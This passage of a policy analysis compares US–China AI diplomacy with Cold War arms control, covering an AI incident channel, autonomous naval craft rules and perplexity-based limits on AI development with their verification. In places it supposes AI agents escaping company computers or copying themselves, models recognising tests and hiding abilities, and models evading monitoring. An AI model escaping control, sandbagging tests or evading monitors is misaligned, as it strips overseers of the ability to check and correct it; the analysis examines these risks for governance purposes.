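Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two presidents had agreed on "minimum guardrails", and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not its definition. Xinhua's account does not mention the guardrails,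 the channel or the dialogue, and it is hard to know what the guardrails would consist of. At the wider Asia-Pacific meeting the same day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November exchange. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" it, so the governments may count the presidents' conversation, or talks between their officials that week, as the exchange. If they do, the dialogue is not yet the kind of regular meeting of specialists that made the naval agreement work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

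### What each side would have to report

Bessent said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But a week after his speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The table compares the public terms with the 1971 nuclear accidents agreement.

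| | Nuclear accidents agreement (1971) | AI incident channel (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Four kinds, such as a possible accidental detonation or unidentified objects on warning systems | "Incidents", which Bessent called serious. No public definition |
| Duty to report | For three of the four kinds | None in the public texts |
| Speed | Immediately, or before a planned launch | Prompt, with no public deadline |
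| Duty to limit the damage | The weapon's owner must try to make it safe | None in the public texts |
| Line for urgent messages | The Hotline | A new channel, staff unknown |
| What follows a report | Not specified | Not public |

The 1971 agreement also left much to each government's judgement, but its list was still useful because an officer who saw unidentified objects on radar could find that situation in the text and know that his government had to notify the other side. An official who learns that an AI agent has got out of a company's computers has no such list.

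Parts of the old list would carry over fairly well. A model that its developer can no longer control and that may be running on foreign computers resembles a weapon that might go off by accident. An attack on a power grid by unrecognised software resembles the unidentified objects. At a Brookings discussion in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested a simpler test: whether a fast-moving incident is crossing or might cross a border. Kyle Chan of Brookings wanted to put off deciding what each side must disclose. He proposed "selective sharing", in which the two governments begin with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and gradually add more (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)).

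Most advanced AI models belong to companies, whereas nuclear weapons belonged to governments. A company will usually learn of an accident first and may not want to tell anyone, in which case its government couldn't report it. Bessent's phrase about each side's own models raises a further difficulty, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anybody can copy the model and run it. If criminals in a third country used a published Chinese model to attack an American hospital, the model's developer might never find out, and then Beijing couldn't report the attack.

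Governments would often have a selfish reason to send a warning. Suppose an American AI agent escapes and damages a Chinese port's computers. American officials think Beijing is 20 per cent likely to take this for a deliberate attack if they stay silent, and 5 per cent likely if they explain and Beijing believes them. If a misreading would do the United States 100 units of harm, an explanation that Beijing believes would prevent 15 units on average (0.15 × 100). If the embarrassment and lost secrets from explaining would do 10 units of harm, Washington should send the explanation.

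If Beijing would believe the message only half the time, the chance of a misreading falls only to 12.5 per cent. The message is then worth 7.5, and Washington does better to keep quiet. Washington also does better to keep quiet if the agent has left no trace in China, because Beijing then has nothing to misread. Self-interest alone would therefore produce warnings only about accidents that the other side is going to notice anyway, and only if that side is inclined to believe them.

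Each side would be more likely to believe the other's messages if earlier ones about small matters had been accurate. That is a good reason to exchange routine messages like those the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers carry, and to develop what *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls a habit of talking.

### A warning about broken cryptography

On 5 December 2026 the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

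The public terms did not require Washington to tell Beijing about the discovery before it was announced, because the two texts create a channel but no duty to use it. It is also doubtful that the discovery was an "incident", since no model had escaped and nobody had attacked anything. The models had produced dangerous knowledge by doing what their developers asked. One could argue for a broader reading, because the dialogue is supposed to cover shared risks, and Chinese banks and hospitals also depend on cryptography. But if every dangerous discovery counted as an incident, each government would have to report its best new weapons.

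A warning could have given away several advantages. An intelligence service that can break a cipher can read messages its rival still sends with it, and perhaps old ones it recorded. Once the rival knows the cipher is broken, it will switch to another. A warning would also have shown Beijing how capable the unreleased American models were. The largest loss would probably have come from naming the algorithm, because mathematicians can find a weakness much sooner when they know which algorithm has one.

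A hypothetical example shows why the level of detail in a warning matters. Suppose American networks need seven months to change their cryptography, and Chinese researchers would need twelve months to find the weakness without help. The networks would then be safe with five months to spare. They would still be safe if a general warning shortened the Chinese search to nine months, but a detailed warning that shortened it to three would leave them exposed for four months.

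A general warning would have given away little in this case, because the companies were about to publish much the same information themselves and Beijing would have learned it only a few days early. But the warning would have been of limited use, since Chinese engineers would not have known which systems to fix first. The same details help both defenders and attackers, which makes this an unusually severe form of the transparency–security trade-off.

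The United States did share the discovery with its ally Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that it was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Rivals have rarely been so open about codes, and even the Hotline let each side keep its own ciphers secret. A channel that depended on either side reporting such discoveries would probably fail the first time one of them made one. The two governments could more realistically promise to warn each other when someone is already using a weakness to attack civilian systems in both countries, since both would want the attacks to stop.

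### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China already have several crisis lines, but these lines have a poor record. The two governments set up a direct line between their presidents in 1998. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. President Bill Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take the call for about a week. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan, and American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a senior official in Beijing.

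The defence ministries got their own line in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, the senior White House official for Asia, complained that when Americans used the hotline, it rang for hours in an empty room. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The Chinese ministry refused, and later said that the United States had not created the proper atmosphere. China has also cancelled scheduled contacts in protest, including several military talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022.

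Kosygin, by contrast, opened the Hotline exchange of June 1967 himself and kept it up throughout the war.

Analysts usually give two explanations for the Chinese silences. The first is that Chinese officials are not allowed to speak for their government in a crisis until the party leadership has decided what to say. The second is that Beijing objects to American patrols near its coast and suspects that a good crisis line would make Washington feel safe enough to send more. Jervis had a similar worry about measures against accidental war.

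The second explanation applies less to AI because it concerns patrols that Beijing wants to discourage, not escaped models. The first applies fully, and there may be less time to respond, since an AI agent can copy itself or attack a thousand computers while officials wait for instructions. It would therefore help if technical staff on both sides could exchange basic facts, such as which systems an agent had reached and how to block it, without asking their leaders first. Neither government has announced that its staff will have this authority.

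### Chips, rivalry and the value of talking

Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who thought the new restrictions threatened the improvement in relations. In Grieco's terms, a government adopts export controls when it cares a great deal about relative gains. The controls reduce American companies' sales, and the US government accepts the loss because it expects China to lose more.

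The race is also close. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models scored about 3 per cent below the best American ones on standard tests, down from 15 per cent early in the year. Test scores can understate the gap in practical ability, and American companies also have stronger models that they have not released. Still, a government that thinks its lead is shrinking will be more careful about what it tells its rival.

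This suggests that the two sides will struggle to agree on anything that affects their relative position. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, thought farm trade would be easier to advance than AI or chips, and that early results in farm trade might build trust (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But this does not rule out an incident channel. The superpowers opened the Hotline while they were building missiles as fast as they could.

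Supporters of the channel argue that the two countries need it because they distrust each other. Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found it remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks while incidents with advanced models multiplied. Chan added that even a limited official dialogue matters on the Chinese side because it shows officials that their leaders approve of the subject. Officials without that approval may not dare to answer.

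Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, made a more hard-headed case for talking in July. She said that it gives Washington "visibility into where China is going", and that a country that stops talking can't learn its rival's vulnerabilities, much less exploit them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Her argument may persuade American sceptics, but it would also give a Chinese official who read it good reason to say as little as possible. The Iraqi officials who kept inspectors out of Saddam Hussein's palaces similarly suspected that the inspectors wanted to learn Iraq's vulnerabilities.

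James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, is more doubtful about the whole approach. Asked at the October discussion whether arms control was a suitable model for AI at this stage, he said "the short answer is no". He thought the two governments saw the risks too differently and lacked the data needed to negotiate, and he preferred to work on standards and guidelines. This is a strong objection to a treaty limiting AI, but a weaker one to an incident channel. The superpowers set up the Hotline without needing to count each other's weapons, nine years before they agreed on any limits on their missiles.

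A more serious doubt is whether the channel will be available when someone needs it. Announcing it was easy, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The American side also seems to depend heavily on Bessent, as the Geneva talks depended on a few officials who left with Biden. Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, saw the September agreements as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" than personal diplomacy can, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump's term ends in January 2029.

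## Rules of conduct for military AI on the model of the Incidents at Sea Agreement

The AI incident channel deals with accidents involving AI models. Armed forces also use AI to steer drones and ships, which already operate close to other countries' forces. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and hit it, and the drone crashed. According to *Uncrewed but Confident* in War on the Rocks, the fighter's behaviour would have broken the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The agreement covers only "manned" military aircraft, and it defines a warship as one with a commissioned officer in command and a crew under naval discipline, so an uncrewed patrol boat doesn't qualify.

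### The proposal

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They worried about craft steered by software, without a human operator, in places where rival forces meet. A human captain can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but they thought no AI system of the time could. AI models have since become far better at following broad instructions, which weakens this argument. Still, a navy cannot know how a rival's software will react, and common rules would make its reactions easier to predict.

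Besides the 1972 agreement, Horowitz and Scharre drew on prize law, the rules on how warships and privateers could stop and seize other vessels in wartime. Captains who spent months beyond the reach of their governments needed rules they could apply alone, and so do autonomous craft. Prize law also shows how such rules fail. In the First World War, submarines could obey it only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare.

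The agreement would set rules for how autonomous craft behave near other forces. One possible rule is a "shoot-second posture", under which a craft fires only after it is fired on. If every navy followed this rule, no autonomous craft would start a fight on purpose, but one could still do so by mistake. Suppose the software wrongly registers an attack in one in 10,000 encounters, and rival craft meet 5,000 times a year. The chance of at least one mistaken shot in a year is then about 39 per cent (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰), and the other craft, following the same rule, would return fire.

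Navies could also mark their autonomous craft with paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast. Fighter pilots similarly tip a wing to show a rival the missiles underneath. But a marking is weaker evidence than a visible missile, because a navy can paint anything on a hull. "Level of autonomy" is also vague, and operators have sometimes caused accidents because they misunderstood their own systems.

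Governments could keep autonomous craft out of some areas, such as airliner routes or waters that two countries claim. But a government may fear that staying out of disputed waters will look like giving up its claim. Horowitz and Scharre also mention exclusive economic zones, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from a coast where a country controls fishing and drilling. The United States would probably refuse to keep autonomous craft out of these zones, because that would let China exclude American drones from waters where the United States insists that its crewed ships may operate.

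Finally, the two militaries would tell each other about planned deployments in disputed areas and meet to discuss incidents. They might also set up a hotline to use during an incident.

The idea of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for military AI has received little funding or attention. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether such an agreement was feasible. After a workshop for the project, one participant guessed that the group had spent more hours on the subject that day than everyone before them combined.

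CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) went further and drafted rules for American and Chinese drones in the air and at sea. It argues that a ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic, partly because armed forces already use weapons that come close, such as Israel's Harpy, which can find and attack a target on its own. It recommends that the United States and its allies first adopt some rules on their own, then negotiate small changes to existing agreements with China, and only then seek a fuller agreement. That agreement would give crewed and uncrewed craft common radio frequencies and ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. Either side could exempt its uncrewed craft at any time from everything except the nuclear ban.

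This exemption would make the rules easier to sign, but a government would probably use it in a crisis, when a misunderstanding is most dangerous. CNAS accepts that its rules might not survive a crisis, but sees a possible benefit because a government could show resolve by shooting down a drone without killing anyone. That is a stronger response than a protest and a milder one than attacking a crewed ship.

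### An autonomous boat and a destroyer

Suppose an American destroyer is refueling in the South China Sea, steaming beside a supply ship at 13 knots with hoses running between them. A Chinese autonomous patrol boat approaches from the right at 25 knots, on a collision course at right angles to theirs. When the boat is two nautical miles away, the gap is closing at about 28 knots, so the destroyer has a little over four minutes before a collision.

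When two ships cross, the one with the other on its right normally gives way, which here would be the destroyer. But a ship that is refuelling cannot turn freely, so it hoists a ball, a diamond and another ball, and other vessels must keep clear. A human captain who overlooked the signal would probably notice the hoses. If the boat's software detects neither, it will apply the ordinary rule and keep the boat on its course.

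The destroyer's captain radios the boat and gets no answer. If he needs three minutes to disconnect the hoses and get clear, he has about 75 seconds to work out what is happening. The boat may have a software fault, someone may be jamming it, the Chinese navy may have sent it to harass him, or it may be full of explosives.

Whether a captain should fire on a craft that might attack depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose an explosion would do 100 units of harm and sinking a harmless drone would do 10, mostly diplomatic. He should fire if he thinks the chance of an attack is above about 9 per cent (10/110). Sinking a harmless boat with a crew might do 200 units of harm, in which case he should fire only if the chance is above about 67 per cent (200/300). Captains therefore have reason to fire at uncrewed craft on much weaker suspicion than at crewed ones.

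A reply over an agreed radio channel could prevent the shot. If it lowered the captain's estimate from 15 to 5 per cent, he would hold his fire against the drone, as he would have done against a crewed boat even without the reply. But the same figures give a navy a reason not to mark its craft as uncrewed, because a rival would learn from the marking that it could sink or harass the craft with little consequence.

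### Rules that need a captain

Most of the 1972 rules could cover uncrewed craft, though several would need changes.

| 1972 rule | For an uncrewed craft |
|---|---|
| Stay well clear of ships and formations | Applies, but programmers must turn "well clear" into numbers |
| Use standard signals | Needs software that can read flags and lights, or a shared radio channel |
| Do not simulate attacks by aiming weapons | Applies to guns. A drone that is itself a weapon threatens any ship it flies towards |
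| Do not shine powerful lights on a ship's bridge | There is no bridge. The equivalent is blinding the craft's sensors or jamming its control link |
| Give notice of dangerous activities | Applies unchanged |
| Exchange information on incidents and review them yearly | Applies, but nobody aboard can explain what happened |

In 1972 the United States rejected the Soviet proposal for fixed minimum distances. Somebody has to choose a distance for autonomous craft anyway, and the two navies would be safer if they chose it together. But if they publish that a drone will always turn away at 500 yards, for example, a captain can push it wherever he likes by steering towards it. CNAS also warns that a rival may deliberately provoke a drone to learn how its software reacts.

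Discipline is harder to replace. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, a Soviet admiral admitted at a review in the mid-1980s that one of his pilots had broken the agreement and said the man would face punishment. A navy can't punish a drone, but it can correct the software, and one correction may fix every craft of that type, which is more than punishing one pilot achieves. The other side would still have to wait and see whether the correction worked, because no navy is likely to show a rival its code.

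### The US–China agreements of 1998 and 2014

The United States and China have already tried the 1972 model with crewed ships. In January 1998 their defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the American delegation kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because of its Cold War associations. The negotiators copied the yearly meeting, with alternating hosts and confidential discussions, but left out the special signals that American and Soviet captains had used to explain their intentions. In April 2014, 21 Pacific navies, including those of the United States and China, confirmed that they would use a shared set of signals. That November the American and Chinese defence ministers signed a memorandum with rules for encounters between ships, including the 1972 ban on simulating attacks by aiming weapons. They added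 rules for aircraft ten months later.

Dangerous encounters continued under both agreements. In March 2001 a Chinese frigate ordered an American survey ship, the *Bowditch*, to leave China's exclusive economic zone, and the collision near Hainan followed a week later. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels harassed the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship. The crews of two cargo ships tried to snag the cable it was towing, then stopped in front of it, forcing it to make an emergency stop. Under the 2014 rules, CNAS cites close approaches by Chinese warships in 2018 and 2023.

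Still, US and Chinese officers met in Hawaii in May 2026 and again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where they reviewed how the two sides had applied the 2014 rules over the past year, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

The U.S. Naval Institute article offers several reasons why the copy has worked less well than the original. Both governments want their crews to be safe, but China also wants foreign forces out of the waters near its coast. A captain ordered to drive a ship away cannot also keep well clear of it. In 2023 Admiral Samuel Paparo, then nominated to command American forces in the Pacific, said he believed Chinese crews had been "directed to be more aggressive". Publicity makes things worse, because each side now tends to learn of the other's complaints through social media, and an admiral is unlikely to admit a fault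 after millions of people have watched a video of the incident.

Beijing has also repeatedly told its defence ministry to break off military contacts, usually over Taiwan. The American and Soviet navies postponed only one review in the 1980s, for six months in 1985, after an American officer was killed in East Germany. The article suggests this is partly because the 1972 agreement bound the two governments, while those with China bind only the defence ministries, and it recommends a new agreement between the governments. Such an agreement might keep the meetings going, but it would do little about harassment that China's leaders have ordered.

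### Pedrozo's objections

Pedrozo, who worked at the Pentagon on the 1998 agreement, argued in 2012 against a full Incidents at Sea agreement with China. He thought it would give the Chinese navy a status it had not earned. At the time he counted 11 American aircraft carriers and no Chinese ones. China has since put three into service and has more warships than the United States, so this objection is now much weaker. It was questionable even in 2012, because the Soviet navy had obeyed the rules partly to keep its special link with the Americans. He also feared that a Cold War agreement would define the relationship as hostile, but the 1998 negotiators had shown that they could copy the rules without the name.

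His objection about the law of the sea is much stronger. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted their navies to go wherever they liked, while China claims a right to restrict foreign military activity in its economic zone. The U.S. Naval Institute article largely concedes this and says the two sides will "talk past each other" until they agree on which waters are international.

Pedrozo also pointed out that most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from Chinese law-enforcement vessels and civilian boats, which an agreement between navies would not bind. An agreement between governments could cover the law-enforcement vessels, but drones make the problem harder because an outsider often cannot tell who operates one. The US Navy has used uncrewed boats in the Persian Gulf that a private company, Saildrone, operates under contract.

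He added that China had broken its promises to its neighbours, and that the international collision regulations already covered how captains should act. Broken promises are a good reason to want rules whose violations are easy to see, but not a reason to have no rules. The regulations may be enough for two crewed ships whose captains want to avoid a collision, but they were written for ships with crews and do not prohibit aiming a missile launcher at someone.

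### Pledges on human control

Biden and Xi agreed on a broader principle in Lima in November 2024, that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Days later, China's defence minister declined to meet his American counterpart, the first breakdown in their talks in a year (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). Agreement on a principle evidently did not protect the contacts that officers would need in a crisis.

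Horowitz and Scharre had proposed a pledge of this kind in 2021. They thought cheating would do little harm, because most governments would sign only if they already intended to keep humans in charge. But a government that fears a first strike will kill its leaders may want a system that retaliates without them, like the Soviet Union's Perimeter, which was reportedly partly automatic. Giving up such a system could be dangerous, since frightened leaders might launch early on a false alarm.

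According to Bessent, the agreement Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 covers more than nuclear weapons. He told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same sentence he said SI, the administration's term for AI, should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

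Read literally, the wider of these two promises would rule out defences that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, which navies have used for decades. The narrower one does not define "major", and the patrol boat in the example above would almost certainly fall outside it. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in Lima, because it covers an officer who approves a list of targets in ten seconds. The 1973 pledge on nuclear war failed because of similar vagueness.

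A less ambitious document, a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, may prove more useful. At the time of the September 2026 summit, the American and Chinese militaries agreed to conclude it "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua. Officials from both met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Neither that article nor Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), the Chinese account, mentions the memorandum. In mid-November the Russian magazine *Profil* cited a South China Morning Post report that disagreements within the American administration were slowing the talks. The memorandum could help with drones if it named an officer on each side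 who could say within minutes whether one was out of control.

### How a breach would show

CNAS recommends limiting the rules to things the other side can observe, because outsiders can watch what a drone does but cannot read its code. Observable things include a craft's position, speed, markings and broadcasts, and sometimes its weapons. An observer cannot reliably tell whether a human is steering by remote control, what the software will do under attack, or how many small craft are in an area. By this standard, a rule on distance is sound, but a marking that says "autonomous" is doubtful because observers cannot reliably confirm it. Compliance with a rule against firing first cannot be checked before shots are fired.

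Rules on visible behaviour also need no inspectors, so China would have less to object to. Chinese experts tend to think that verification favours the stronger side and that trust should come first.

A visible breach may be hard to interpret, because a navy can blame a deliberate approach on faulty software. CNAS wants craft to signal when their operators have lost control of them, which would help honest navies but also give dishonest ones an excuse. A shared record of incidents would limit how often navies could use that excuse. If real faults occur independently in 1 per cent of encounters, the chance of three or more in ten encounters is about 1 in 9,000. A single bug could cause all three, but the navy would then have to fix it and could not plausibly give the same explanation at the next review.

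Such a record cannot build up for the pledge on nuclear weapons, because satellites cannot show whether a launch order needs a human decision. A government that had automated its retaliation could hide this until the system fired. The ban on nuclear-armed uncrewed craft that CNAS recommends would be easier to check, since observers can at least see the craft. But they could not easily tell what a craft was carrying, and the Pentagon's policy is not to discuss which of its ships and aircraft are carrying nuclear weapons.

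## Limits on AI development compared with SALT and INF

An incident channel or a rule about drones leaves the United States and China free to build the most capable AI they can. A cap or a pause would restrict this, so each government would have to consider what the other could still do within the limit and what it might do in secret. Grieco's k, the weight a state gives to its rival's larger gain, should be about as high for these limits as it was for limits on missile numbers.

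Calls for such limits increased in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that they wanted a government involved because no company can risk slowing down alone. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, went further and called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

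### What a limit would count

In 1972 the SALT negotiators counted missile launchers because satellites could photograph them, although the warheads would cause the destruction. AI negotiators would face a similar choice among limiting the chips a country owns, the computation used in each training run, or what the finished model can do.

A limit on computation is the easiest to write down. Developers count the arithmetic operations that chips perform, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that, some far less, according to the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, recounts that they included models that were the most capable of their time. A treaty that capped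 training runs at 10²⁶ operations would have allowed most of the 2026 Claude models.

A fixed limit on training computation also becomes less effective as training methods improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a training run at the limit would achieve what once took eight times as much computation. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit to hold abilities steady, and each reduction would need a new negotiation.

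OpenAI's leaders prefer to measure the model itself. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If it typically gives the actual next token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A better model that typically gives the actual next token a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, when the model learns from a huge body of text.

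Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt "common limits" on perplexity and other measures, and to cross each limit only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that now read a model's written reasoning. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and said the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Until someone settles these questions, nobody can comply with the proposal or violate it.

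Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and welcomed shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of this one. The most serious is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. These figures appear in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange.

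SALT I had the same weakness. It capped launchers, but both sides put more warheads on each one. Kaplan fears that a cap on pretraining would have a worse effect by pushing companies towards reinforcement learning, where he thinks models are more likely to pick up unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a developer could make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never uses the letter Z gives zero probability to any text that contains one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, however capable it is. An auditor would notice that trick, but there are probably subtler ones.

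Even honestly reported perplexity figures can mislead, because perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split words into many more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models give the same sentence the same overall probability, 1 in 2²⁰. A model that splits the sentence into 10 tokens has a perplexity of 4, while one that splits it into 20 has a perplexity of 2, although it predicts no better. A third party could fix this fairly easily by testing every model on the same text and calculating perplexity per character instead of per token.

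A perplexity limit might still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight models with the same perplexity, ability rose about half as fast over time as it did among the best open-weight models. If this holds for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. It might not, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

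Larsen and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project support a cap but warn that researchers would keep finding better training methods without using them. A company that broke the cap, or a thief who stole the methods, could then advance very quickly. Governments can cause a similar surge after an arms treaty ends by loading stored warheads onto their missiles.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but a rival government would find them harder to check:

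| Measure | What a rival could see from outside | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Large buildings, power lines, some chip sales | What the chips are doing |
| Computation per training run | Very little | Better training methods |
| Perplexity | Only what developers publish | Gains from reinforcement learning |
| Tested abilities | Mostly those of released models | Abilities that the tests do not cover or that a model hides |

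Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when someone is testing them, which makes test results an unreliable basis for a treaty. A government that wanted to stay under a limit would also have little reason to find out whether its model had underperformed. The superpowers could watch each other's missile tests from afar, but outsiders may never have tried the most capable AI models. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, and the one from November scored well above anything the company had released.

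### How inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a country uses its declared computing as it claims and has no large-scale undeclared computing. The INF Treaty involved the same two tasks for missiles. The paper considers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, so verification would not cover smaller projects.

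In a full check, each country might declare its large data centres, and inspectors would count the chips. The operator of each data centre would then declare every large training run, including the code, the data and the resulting model. Computers that both countries had physically secured would rerun randomly chosen pieces of the training and compare the results with the operator's records. If the operator had faked a tenth of the pieces, 30 random samples would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one fake (1 − 0.9³⁰).

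Inspectors also have to check that the operator has declared all of the work done on the chips. They can use power meters to estimate the total. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and inspectors estimate from the meters that they ran at full load for 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days. If the declared runs account for 700,000, the operator has to explain the other 200,000.

Much of this equipment does not exist yet, or nobody has tested it against a determined cheat.

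| Method | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip counts | Needs no new technology, but does need access | Size and location of a country's computing |
| Security features in chips that record their work | Some features are common, but using them for verification raises unsolved problems | Models, data and code |
| Devices that read the traffic between chips | Need design, testing and vetting by both sides | Models, data and code |
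| Power meters and partial reruns | Need research, sensors and jointly secured computers | Training methods, and more if the secured computers leak |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Could start with little preparation | Whatever the staff know |
| Spying | In use | Whatever the spies find |

Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could evade the technical verification methods until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people are nearly ready, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The Soviet germ weapons programme ran for about seventeen years before a senior insider exposed it. SALT depended on satellites, but they are only a supplement in this scheme because a photograph of a data centre does not show what its chips are computing.

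The trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe is probably more severe for AI than it was for missiles, because a spy who steals a model needs only enough chips to run it, while one who steals a missile design still needs a factory and several years. Baker and colleagues therefore want devices that analyse secret data and reveal only whether the operator is complying. The INF neutron measurements worked on the same principle.

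But whichever side builds the devices, the other may suspect it of hiding something in them. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so a Chinese inspector who relied on a chip's own records would be trusting American hardware. The Hotline's designers avoided this problem by using an ordinary Norwegian cipher machine, but a neutral supplier of advanced AI chips would be much harder to find.

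Developers sometimes reveal secrets voluntarily. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures showed competitors the company's progress, but he thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. A government would find it harder to reveal such information to a military rival, especially if it also had to open its data centres.

### How long a rival would have to respond

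Discovering a breach helps only if there is time to respond. Under SALT there were usually years. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, tries to calculate how much time there would be under a pause in AI development.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's discoveries, with the latter at first accounting for about 81 per cent of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it as it catches up, so it takes 12 months to close the six-month gap.

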